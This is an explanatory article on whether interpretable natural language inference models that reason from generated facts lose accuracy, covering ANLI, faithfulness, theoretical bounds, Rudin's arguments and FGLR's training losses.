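# The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in language models that explain their answers with facts

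## What is a language model that explains itself with facts?

A language model that explains itself with facts breaks a text into short, readable statements, judges each one separately, and derives its answer from those judgements. Researchers build such models so that users can see which part of the text decided the answer. An ordinary language model trained for the same task gives only the answer. Researchers disagree about whether explaining answers this way reduces accuracy.

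According to an encyclopedia passage about the *Ottawa Sun*, a Canadian tabloid, the paper first appeared under another name in 1983, Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation acquired it in 1988, and Postmedia acquired the Sun Media papers in April 2015. Does the passage support the claim "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties," contradict it or leave it open?

A standard classifier takes in both texts at once and returns only a label. If it returns the correct label, "contradiction", the user still can't tell which part of the text led to it. It may have been the year 1988, the word "late" or the mention of another takeover.

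Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, gave the same pair to a model that works from a list of seven facts. The model labelled three of them neutral: that the *Ottawa Sun* is a tabloid, that it first appeared in 1983, and that Postmedia acquired Sun Media's papers in 2015. Two near-duplicate facts give 1988 as the year of the Toronto company's purchase. The model labelled both as contradicting the claim, which determined its answer. A reader can check this in a few seconds, and can also see that one fact names the publisher as "Sun Media Toronto" where the passage has only "Sun Media", an error that did not affect the answer here.

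### Natural language inference

The task in this example is natural language inference (NLI). The given text is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it could be either. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails that there are animals outdoors. The claim that some puppies are running to catch a stick is neutral, because it might be true but the caption doesn't mention a stick. The claim that the pets are sitting on a couch is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

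These are everyday judgements rather than formal logic, and they rest on assumptions. A boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by tying each pair to a single scene. About 2,500 crowd workers saw photo captions, but not the photos, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of the corpus, four more people labelled each pair. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98 percent of those cases, but all five agreed in only 58 percent. A later dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), covers ten genres of writing and speech.

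### Fine-tuning a transformer

The classifiers relevant here are transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out a method for training them that is still standard. A network first trains on a large body of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding one output layer and continuing training on labelled examples of a single task. For NLI, the network takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and the output layer gives each of the three labels a score. The label with the highest score is the prediction. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the correct labels score higher. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, builds an SNLI classifier this way, with only a small extra network on top of BERT.

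In small models, nearly all the skill at NLI can come from fine-tuning. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, tested a language model with 0.8 billion parameters on SNLI. Its accuracy was 34.3 percent before fine-tuning, about what guessing among three labels would give, and 91.6 percent afterwards.

The result is a black-box model, which turns text into a label with no step in between that a person can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to models whose owners keep them secret. Anyone can download DeBERTa-base, the transformer that Stacey and colleagues mainly used in these experiments, but they still can't find the reason for a label by inspecting the model's 184 million parameters one by one.

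### ANLI and its three rounds

High scores on SNLI are a poor guide to whether a model has made the intended inference. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI without the premises. It still labelled 71.8 percent of the SNLI test pairs correctly. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using negation when asked for a contradiction, and a model can learn these habits instead of the task.

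The group responded by creating Adversarial NLI (ANLI). A crowd worker received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. A model immediately classified the pair, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in the later rounds. Two other people then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and had the workers try to fool it.

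| Round | Model under attack | Premises | Training pairs | Test pairs | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| R2 | Several RoBERTa models, with R1 and a fact-checking dataset (FEVER) added to the training data | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| R3 | Stronger RoBERTa models, with R2 also added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

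The last column gives the share of all collected hypotheses that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed. It fell by more than half after round 1, while the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Only confirmed errors went into the test sets, so a strong model had already gotten every test item wrong.

One round 3 premise is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. People see that this follows, but the model answered "neutral", and the writer suspected that the word "believed" caused the error. Other hypotheses require arithmetic with dates and ages, an understanding of idioms, or outside knowledge, which was needed for more than half of the items in each round. Numerical items were much rarer by round 3. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*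 (2020) suggests this is probably because a model trained on round 1 should be better with numbers, and writers gradually move towards examples that still fool the model. The premises are also several sentences long, and many of their details don't affect the label.

RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 92.6 percent on SNLI and 47.6, 25.4 and 22.1 percent on the three ANLI rounds. The last two scores are below chance because workers chose items that models had got wrong. With ANLI and FEVER added to its training data, the model scored 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 percent on the three rounds. When trained on the same data with only the hypotheses, it scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 percent, so the premise added less than three points on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test sets. Even so, a score in the mid-forties on those rounds is little evidence that a model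 used the premise, whether as text or as facts.

Newer models do much better on ANLI, but their scores are still well below 100 percent. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report an average over the three rounds of 56.1 percent for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and 75.2 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model without task-specific training. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, reached 77.9 percent on a subset of 400 items per task. When they deleted every noun from the test items, systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. This makes ANLI useful for judging fact-based models. If a list of facts omits something that was in the premise, the omission is more likely to lower a model's score on ANLI than on a benchmark full of shortcuts.

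### Faithful and plausible explanations

Post-hoc explanations are produced after a black-box model has answered, without changing the model. For example, a method might highlight the words whose removal changes the model's scores most, or train another model to write a justification. An inherently interpretable model must instead compute its prediction from something readable, so the explanation is part of the computation.

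Rudin argues that explanations produced after a black-box model makes its predictions must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Users also cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. Even one that reproduces nearly every prediction can give the wrong reasons for them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explainer could mimic the predictions with a rule about race that the model never used.

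Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which they often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose that a text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, adds a note to the black-box classifier's answer about the *Ottawa Sun*, saying that the sale took place in 1988, not the late nineties. The note is correct about the passage and plausible, but it is no evidence of how the classifier reached its answer.

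Asking people whether an explanation helps them does not show whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness to the user as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

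Jacovi and Goldberg regard the label "inherently interpretable" as a claim that a model's makers have to prove. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word contributes inside a transformer. Some researchers took these for built-in explanations until others cast doubt on their faithfulness. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable criterion. The model must use the readable part to compute its output, so that changing that part directly changes the output. In the *Ottawa Sun* example, one could change 1988 to 1998 in both facts and see whether the answer changes.

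Stacey and colleagues' system, Fact-Generated Logical Reasoning (FGLR), meets this criterion by design, because fixed rules derive the answer only from the facts' labels. But a transformer assigns those labels, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not interpretable. The user can see which fact decided the answer but not why the model judged that fact to be a contradiction. This fits the view of Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, that interpretability comes in degrees and depends on who is looking.

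### What the readable step can be

Stacey and colleagues use the word "atom" for each unit that a model judges separately. In atomic inference, the model gives each atom a definite label rather than a score to average, and fixed rules turn the labels into an answer. Atoms come in several sizes, and some readable steps do not consist of atoms.

- Word spans: *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) cuts the hypothesis into short stretches of words and identifies the ones responsible for the label.
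- Sentences: *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) splits a long premise into segments and aggregates the judgements on them.
- Generated facts: a language model rewrites the premise as a list of statements, each with one piece of information, as in the *Ottawa Sun* example.
- Graphs: Boufouss and colleagues turn both texts into triples such as "coach, CapableOf, watch", and their classifier receives only the triples.
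- Concepts: in a concept bottleneck, which Gao and colleagues describe, the prediction must pass through a layer of named concepts.
- Written reasoning: the model writes out its steps before the answer, a form that Sun discusses under its usual name, chain-of-thought.

### What a fair test requires

To find out what a readable step costs, one needs two models that differ in that step and in nothing else. Both start from the same base model and train on the same labelled pairs with the same care. One receives the full text, the other only the facts (or spans, or triples). Boufouss and colleagues call the difference the price of interpretability:

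price = accuracy from the full text − accuracy from the readable step alone

A negative price would mean that the readable step had helped.

Published comparisons often lack a full-text twin, which is the same base model fine-tuned on the full text of the same training pairs. Without one, a weak baseline can hide the accuracy lost by using facts. Suppose a fact-based model built on a new transformer scores 72 percent and its full-text twin scores 80, a loss of 8 points. If the fact-based model is compared only with the best published black-box model, which uses a transformer several years older and scores 71, the better base model hides that loss. Extra training data can hide it too. If the fact-based model reached 72 only because it trained on twice as many pairs as its rival, the comparison measures the effect of the extra data as well as the effect of using facts.

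Comparing an interpretable model with the wrong baseline can hide a loss of accuracy. The graph model of Boufouss and colleagues roughly matches the published RoBERTa-large on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, but falls well short of the full-text version of the same model. It is just as easy to exaggerate the loss, and Rudin mocks comparisons that make interpretable models look hopeless by setting a decision-tree method from 1984 against a deep network from 2018.

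Measuring a small loss of accuracy requires repeated runs. When Stacey and colleagues trained the ordinary DeBERTa-base on ANLI ten times with different random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.66 points. Two runs of the same model will therefore often differ by more than half a point, so a loss of that size, measured from one run each of an interpretable model and an ordinary one, is very weak evidence that interpretability lowers accuracy.

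Generated facts also make it harder to compare a fact-based system fairly with a full-text model, because a separate language model has to write the facts. Stacey and colleagues used GPT-3, which is far larger than DeBERTa-base, so their fact-based system had a powerful component that the full-text model lacked. This advantage remains even when both systems use the same base model and training pairs. So a test of generated facts also has to vary which model writes them and how much of the task that model is shown.

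## Why would interpretability cost accuracy?

A short mathematical argument shows that predicting from a readable summary can never raise the best achievable accuracy and may lower it. But this result applies to the best possible predictor, and real models are trained on limited data and fall short of that.

### Fewer models to choose from

Training a classifier means picking one from a large set of candidates, such as every possible setting of a transformer's weights. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat a demand for interpretability as a restriction on that choice. They write H for the full set and H_I for the part of it that someone has judged interpretable. The risk R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Every member of H_I also belongs to H, so

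lowest R(h) in H ≤ lowest R(h) in H_I

If the best classifier overall is interpretable, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy. Otherwise, the restriction excludes that classifier. The inequality doesn't depend on how interpretability is defined, so it holds for short decision trees, linear models or anything else a user might accept.

### What a summary can lose

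The other half of the argument is about information. Let X be the input (premise and hypothesis), Y the correct label, and Z a summary of X, such as a list of facts plus the hypothesis. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If whoever writes the summary works from X alone, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data-processing inequality. Rewriting a text can discard information about the label but cannot add any. (A language model that had memorised the test labels would be an exception, because it would be using more than X.) The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps everything in X that bears on the label. Barbiero and colleagues use the term "lossless latent space" for a smaller set of variables that roughly meets this condition.

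An imaginary test set consists of passages about the *Ottawa Sun*. Half date the Toronto company's purchase to 1988 and half to 1998. The hypothesis is always that the purchase happened in the late 1990s. The full text always determines the label, so it carries one bit of information about the label, and a perfect classifier scores 100 percent.

Now suppose that a language model turns each passage into facts but, for one passage in five, leaves out the year and writes only "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the *Ottawa Sun*". For those passages, the fact list is the same whichever year the passage gave, so I(Y;Z) falls to 0.8 bits. The best possible accuracy falls to 90 percent, because a classifier can get the 80 percent of cases with a date right and guess half of the rest correctly. A real classifier would probably do worse. An undated fact neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so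 a classifier that judges by the fact alone answers "neutral", gets all of those cases wrong and scores 80 percent.

### Learning from limited data

Both inequalities describe the best predictor that exists. For a trained model, Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk into two parts:

risk = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the lowest risk of any candidate in the set. Estimation error is the extra risk from choosing a worse candidate because it looked better on the finite training sample. Restricting the set to interpretable models never lowers approximation error, but it can lower estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer candidates that might look better than they are. The restriction lowers accuracy only if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls.

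Suppose the best black-box candidate has an error rate of 5 percent, and training on a small sample adds 10 points, for a total of 15 percent. The best fact-based candidate has an error rate of 8 percent, but training adds only 4 points, for a total of 12 percent, so the fact-based model is more accurate. With a hundred times as much data, the added error might shrink to 1 point for the black box and 0.4 points for the fact-based model. The totals would then be 6 percent and 8.4 percent, making the black box more accurate.

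These invented numbers follow a standard bound. If training picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes on m examples, then with probability 1 − δ its estimation error is at most of the order of

√((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / m)

The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a set of classifiers as the size of the largest group of examples that the set can label in every possible way. As the number of training examples, m, grows, the benefit of a less flexible set fades, while any gap in approximation error remains. Requiring interpretability must therefore reduce accuracy when data are plentiful for the larger, unrestricted set and every interpretable candidate is less accurate than the best black box.

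It is unclear whether ANLI meets the first condition. Its training set is small for a network the size of DeBERTa-base, but the network has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining. The analysis also assumes two labels and an exact search for the fewest training mistakes, and neither assumption holds when a transformer is fine-tuned on ANLI. The analysis shows how interpretability can reduce accuracy but doesn't predict by how much.

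A good readable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. No efficient algorithm can learn such rules in general and return them in that short form unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists think is false. Learning becomes feasible if the algorithm may instead return one long list of three-way conditions. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are up to 8,000 such conditions to consider. The long version gives the same answers, but few people would call it readable.

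### When another model writes the summary

The data-processing inequality also ignores how hard information is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. In principle, the message contains all the information in the plain text, since unlimited computation would break the code. But a language classifier can do almost nothing with it, and decrypting it first makes the label far easier to predict.

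Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of models that the predictor is allowed to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average prediction loss (the negative log of the probability assigned to the correct answer) that any model in V can reach with X as input. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. Processing the input can increase I_V, but not mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that features in general create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

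Generated facts can help a small classifier by supplying inferences or knowledge it may lack. Suppose a passage gives a woman's birth and death dates as 3 March 1921 and 9 June 1990, and the hypothesis is that she lived to seventy. A large language model might write the fact "She died aged 69," so the classifier no longer has to subtract the dates. The large model might also add that a town is in Belgium where the passage gives only the town's name. Neither addition breaks the data-processing inequality, because the inequality describes an ideal predictor that could subtract the dates and identify the town's location without help, while DeBERTa-base may be unable to do so.

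For a similar reason, the inequality between H and H_I does not apply here. A system that combines GPT-3 with DeBERTa-base is not a restricted version of DeBERTa-base, so it could be more accurate than DeBERTa-base alone.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. After working on applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and lending, she had not found a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, mostly tables in which each row is a case and each column (age, prior arrests, overdue payments) already means something to a person.

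Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison doesn't show that the rules can match the best machine-learned black box.

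Two of Rudin's other cases are closer to that test. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model did just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved accuracy significantly. A comparison on a fixed benchmark such as ANLI would not show this kind of benefit.

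Rudin explains these ties with the Rashomon set, a name based on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The set contains every model f in a class whose loss L(f) is within a small margin ε of the best model's loss:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains one simple enough to read. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, then any wide enough region of accurate models must include a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which this can be proved. Under the definition in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

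The good models in a class form its Rashomon set. Nobody can list them all when the class is large, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for judging the set's size. If several very different algorithms score about the same on the data, the set is probably large.

### Recent tests on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven generalized additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. An additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the results, so a user can plot how age alone changes a prediction. They found no strict trade-off after 68,500 runs with extensive tuning. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an interpretable neural network. The network matched every black-box baseline on two datasets. On another, it fell slightly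 behind XGBoost and random forests, which both combine many decision trees.

Interpretable models don't always match the accuracy of black-box models on tabular data, though. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes older tests by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-discovery tasks. Random forests were more accurate than the main interpretable method, by less than 5 percent on average.

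The type of restriction matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. When the task was to predict a number, boosted additive models ranked highest and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. When the task was to predict one of two classes, most methods overlapped so much that no stable ranking emerged. The rule of thumb above would lead us to expect this overlap if Rashomon sets are large.

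### Why language may be different

Rudin's more recent work gives a reason to doubt that her argument applies to language. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, where the same input can have different outcomes, as when two people with identical records differ in whether they are arrested again. Noise makes complicated models generalise worse, which pushes analysts towards simpler ones and leaves many models about equally good. Rudin classes vision and language as non-noisy problems, says the effect may be weaker there, and notes that very complex neural networks dominate both.

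Natural language inference does not fit neatly into that class, since annotators often disagree about the label. But Rudin's argument requires more than noise. It also requires simple functions that closely approximate the good complicated ones, and with raw text it is unclear what those simple functions would be. Unlike a credit file, which has a column for overdue payments, a passage is a string of words, and whether "1988" matters depends on the rest of the passage and on the hypothesis.

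Generating a list of facts is an attempt to build the missing table columns. Rudin's evidence from tables supports using simple rules to turn the facts' labels into an answer, but it is little help in estimating how much accuracy a model loses by writing and labelling the facts.

### Tests on images

Images raise the same problem, since pixels are not meaningful features either. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy concept bottlenecks lose on two kinds of image.

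For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical signs that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs. The best bottleneck models had an average error (root mean square) of 0.418 on the grading scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. They also needed far fewer training examples to match the standard network's accuracy, which fits the idea that a helpful structure reduces estimation error.

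The bottleneck reduced accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The standard network had an error rate of 17.5 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for a bottleneck that learned the attributes first and the species afterwards. Training both stages together lowered the bottleneck's error rate to 19.9 percent, 2.4 points above the standard network's.

Interpretability may reduce accuracy more than that small loss suggests. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the attributes that people had marked in each bird photo, without the photo. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 percent of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is above 70 percent. The models' attribute scores evidently contain information beyond the named attributes.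 A score for "curved beak", for example, can reflect signs of the species elsewhere in the photo, which is a form of leakage. When the researchers limited one network to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its attribute scores fell from 72 to 43 percent.

A model can exceed the 37.5 percent figure because only one person labelled each photo, sometimes wrongly, and a network can pick up subtle differences that yes-or-no labels miss. Saralajew and colleagues still consider the gap between that figure and the models' accuracy too large for the attribute labels alone to explain. Gao and colleagues describe designs that add an open side channel around the concepts to recover lost accuracy, but the explanation then no longer covers the whole computation.

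## How does a model reach an answer from a list of generated facts?

FGLR predicts a label using only the hypothesis and the facts generated from the premise. A large language model generates the facts, a smaller model scores each one separately against the hypothesis, and fixed rules turn those scores into a label.

### From premise to label

Stacey and colleagues gave GPT-3 each premise with four worked examples and the instruction "List all the facts we explicitly know from the premise:". GPT-3 wrote an average of 4.7 facts per ANLI premise. At test time, a more capable version of GPT-3 added one hypothesis-conditioned fact, generated from both the premise and the hypothesis.

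DeBERTa-base then encodes each fact together with the whole hypothesis, turning fact i and the hypothesis into a list of numbers, R_i. Because the model encodes each fact separately, it cannot use fact 2 when it scores fact 5.

Two small detectors receive R_i. One scores how far the fact contradicts the hypothesis, and the other how far the fact entails it. The contradiction score is

ã_c,i = σ(W_c2 tanh(W_c1 R_i + b_c1) + b_c2)

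Training sets the weights W and b. The tanh function maps each number to between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid function σ maps the final result to between 0 and 1. The entailment score, ã_e,i, comes from the same formula with separate weights.

Three rules, applied in order, give the answer:

1. If any fact has a contradiction score above 0.5, the answer is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any fact has an entailment score above 0.5, the answer is entailment.
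3. Otherwise, the answer is neutral.

No particular fact is responsible for an answer of neutral, which means only that none passed either threshold.

### The *Ottawa Sun* example in full

The hypothesis is that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the *Ottawa Sun* in the late nineties. The table shows the seven facts in shortened form, with labels from FGLR and from FactAI, the comparison system not trained on facts. The labels are real, but the scores are invented to show how the rules work.

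| Fact | Contradiction score (invented) | Entailment score (invented) | FGLR's label | FactAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The paper is a daily tabloid in Ottawa, Ontario | 0.02 | 0.03 | Neutral | Neutral |
| 2. The paper is a tabloid | 0.01 | 0.03 | Neutral | Neutral |
| 3. Its publisher is Sun Media Toronto | 0.04 | 0.06 | Neutral | Neutral |
| 4. It began in 1983 as the *Ottawa Sunday Herald* | 0.10 | 0.04 | Neutral | Neutral |
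| 5. The Toronto company, under its name at the time, bought it in 1988 | 0.91 | 0.20 | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| 6. Postmedia bought Sun Media's papers in April 2015 | 0.32 | 0.05 | Neutral | Contradiction |
| 7. The Toronto company bought it in 1988 (hypothesis-conditioned) | 0.95 | 0.25 | Contradiction | Not given this fact |

Facts 5 and 7 both have contradiction scores above 0.5, so the first rule applies and FGLR answers "contradiction", which is correct. Either fact alone would have been enough. If both had scored 0.45, no fact would have passed either threshold and the answer would have been "neutral".

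FactAI also answers "contradiction", but one of its reasons is wrong. Postmedia's purchase in 2015 doesn't rule out any earlier purchase by the Toronto company, including one in the late nineties. The mistake has no effect here because fact 5 alone makes the answer "contradiction". If the hypothesis had put the purchase in the late eighties, fact 5 would entail it and the right answer would be "entailment". But if FactAI still labelled fact 6 a contradiction, the first rule would override fact 5 and the answer would be wrong.

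Another of Stacey and colleagues' examples is harder to judge. The premise describes the Aberdeen Fortress Royal Engineers, who served on the Western Front in the First World War, converted to air defence in the 1930s and served in that role in the Second World War. The hypothesis is that they served in air defence in the First World War. In one fact, GPT-3 included the conversion and the unit's air defence service in the Second World War, but left out the date of the conversion. FGLR labels this fact a contradiction, and Stacey and colleagues count the label as correct. Read strictly, the fact doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because a unit that converted before 1914 could have served in air defence in both wars. The label therefore depends on a natural reading of the fact, although a strict rule turns the label into an answer.

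### Learning to label facts without fact labels

ANLI has a label for each premise–hypothesis pair but not for individual facts. FGLR therefore has to learn which facts contradict a hypothesis from labels that apply only to the premise as a whole.

The method goes back to *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018), which trained a network to mark individual words using only labels for whole sentences. In one test, the labels showed whether a sentence from a scientific text expressed uncertainty, and the network had to find the words responsible. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 73.3 out of 100, compared with 79.1 for a network trained on word labels. Both networks did much worse at finding errors in learners' essays, scoring 28.3 and 34.8 respectively.

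FGLR uses the same approach with facts in place of words. Its central component is the fact loss, which for the contradiction detector is

fact loss_c = (max_i ã_c,i − y_c)²

Here max_i ã_c,i is the highest contradiction score on the list. The target y_c is 1 if the pair's label is contradiction and 0 if it is neutral or entailment.

Suppose the *Ottawa Sun* pair were a training example. The list would have only the first six facts, because FGLR trains without hypothesis-conditioned facts. Early in training, the scores might be 0.30, 0.28, 0.31, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.40 (also invented). The label is contradiction, so the loss is (0.46 − 1)² = 0.29. Only the highest score enters the formula, so the training step adjusts the network to raise the score of fact 5.

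The detector could easily have started by giving fact 6 the highest score. The same training step would then have raised the wrong score and taught the model to make FactAI's mistake. Pairs with other labels can correct this. For example, the same premise could be paired with an invented hypothesis, that the paper has a large sports section. The label is neutral, so y_c is 0 and the loss is the square of the highest score. Training lowers that score until another fact has the highest score, then lowers that one too, and the loss reaches zero only when every score is zero.

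A contradiction label thus requires at least one high score on the list, while the other two labels require every score to be low. A detector that gave high scores to any fact about a takeover would incur large losses on neutral and entailment pairs, so training on enough varied pairs should favor one that gives high scores only when a fact's date clashes with the hypothesis. The detector should also treat duplicates such as facts 5 and 7 alike, since similar inputs tend to get similar scores, even though the loss never requires a second high score.

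### Why the maximum?

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem multiple instance learning. The training data give one label for a whole "bag" of items, and a bag counts as positive if at least one item in it is positive. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) describes two ways to turn item scores into a bag score. One takes the maximum. The other, noisy-or, treats each score as a separate probability and calculates the chance that at least one item is positive:

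1 − (1 − ã_1)(1 − ã_2) … (1 − ã_m)

Noisy-or would suit FGLR badly because it can predict a contradiction when no single fact comes close to contradicting the hypothesis. If seven facts each had a contradiction score of 0.1, noisy-or would give 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, just enough for "contradiction". Taking the maximum would give 0.1, and any contradiction it did predict could be traced to a specific fact. Training with the maximum also matches the rule that FGLR uses at test time.

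*Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) contrasts the maximum, which sends all of the training signal to one item, with an average, which spreads it equally over all items. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that sending the whole signal to one item can make training unstable and lead to poor generalisation. An early wrong guess, such as fact 6 in the example above, gets all the credit for the label.

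### The instance loss

FGLR has a second loss that reaches every fact. The contradiction detector gives each fact another number, z_c,i, from a separate linear layer applied to R_i. It then combines these numbers in a weighted sum, with more weight on facts that have high contradiction scores:

a_c,i = ã_c,i / (ã_c,1 + … + ã_c,m)

z_c = a_c,1 z_c,1 + … + a_c,m z_c,m

instance loss_c = (σ(w_c3 z_c + b_c3) − y_c)²

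The first line normalises the contradiction scores into weights that add up to 1. For the first six facts in the table, the scores add up to 1.40, so fact 5 gets a weight of 0.91 / 1.40 = 0.65 and fact 6 gets 0.23. The other four share the remaining 0.12. If the z values are −2, −2, −2, −1, 3 and 0, w_c3 is 1 and b_c3 is 0, the weighted sum is 1.78. The sigmoid turns this into 0.86, so the instance loss is (0.86 − 1)², or about 0.02.

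FGLR needs to base its decisions on the scores before they are normalised. Attention layers usually use a softmax function, which makes the weights add up to 1 and tends to favour a single item. Rei and Søgaard point out that a sentence can contain several words of interest or none, and a list of facts can likewise contain several contradictions or none. Under softmax, two equally strong contradictions could score at most 0.5 each, so neither would pass the threshold, and the weights would still add up to 1 if there were no contradictions. With a sigmoid for each fact, facts 5 and 7 can both score above 0.9, and every fact on a list with no contradictions can score close to 0.

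The entailment detector has the same two losses, and the total is

loss = fact loss_c + fact loss_e + λ (instance loss_c + instance loss_e)

The setting λ controls how much the instance losses count. Stacey and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1 and chose 0.9. In the worked example, the contradiction detector contributes (0.91 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.03. With the same scores on a neutral pair, the fact loss alone would be 0.91², or about 0.83.

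FGLR ignores z_c at test time because z_c mixes information from all the facts. The instance loss only helps shape the scores during training. Removing it makes little difference, but FGLR fails without the fact loss.

### The training rules

The pair's label determines the targets for both detectors:

| Label of the pair | Contradiction target y_c | Entailment target y_e | What this requires of the facts |
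|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1 | None | At least one contradicts the hypothesis |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | None contradicts it and none entails it |
| Entailment | 0 | 1 | None contradicts it and at least one entails it |

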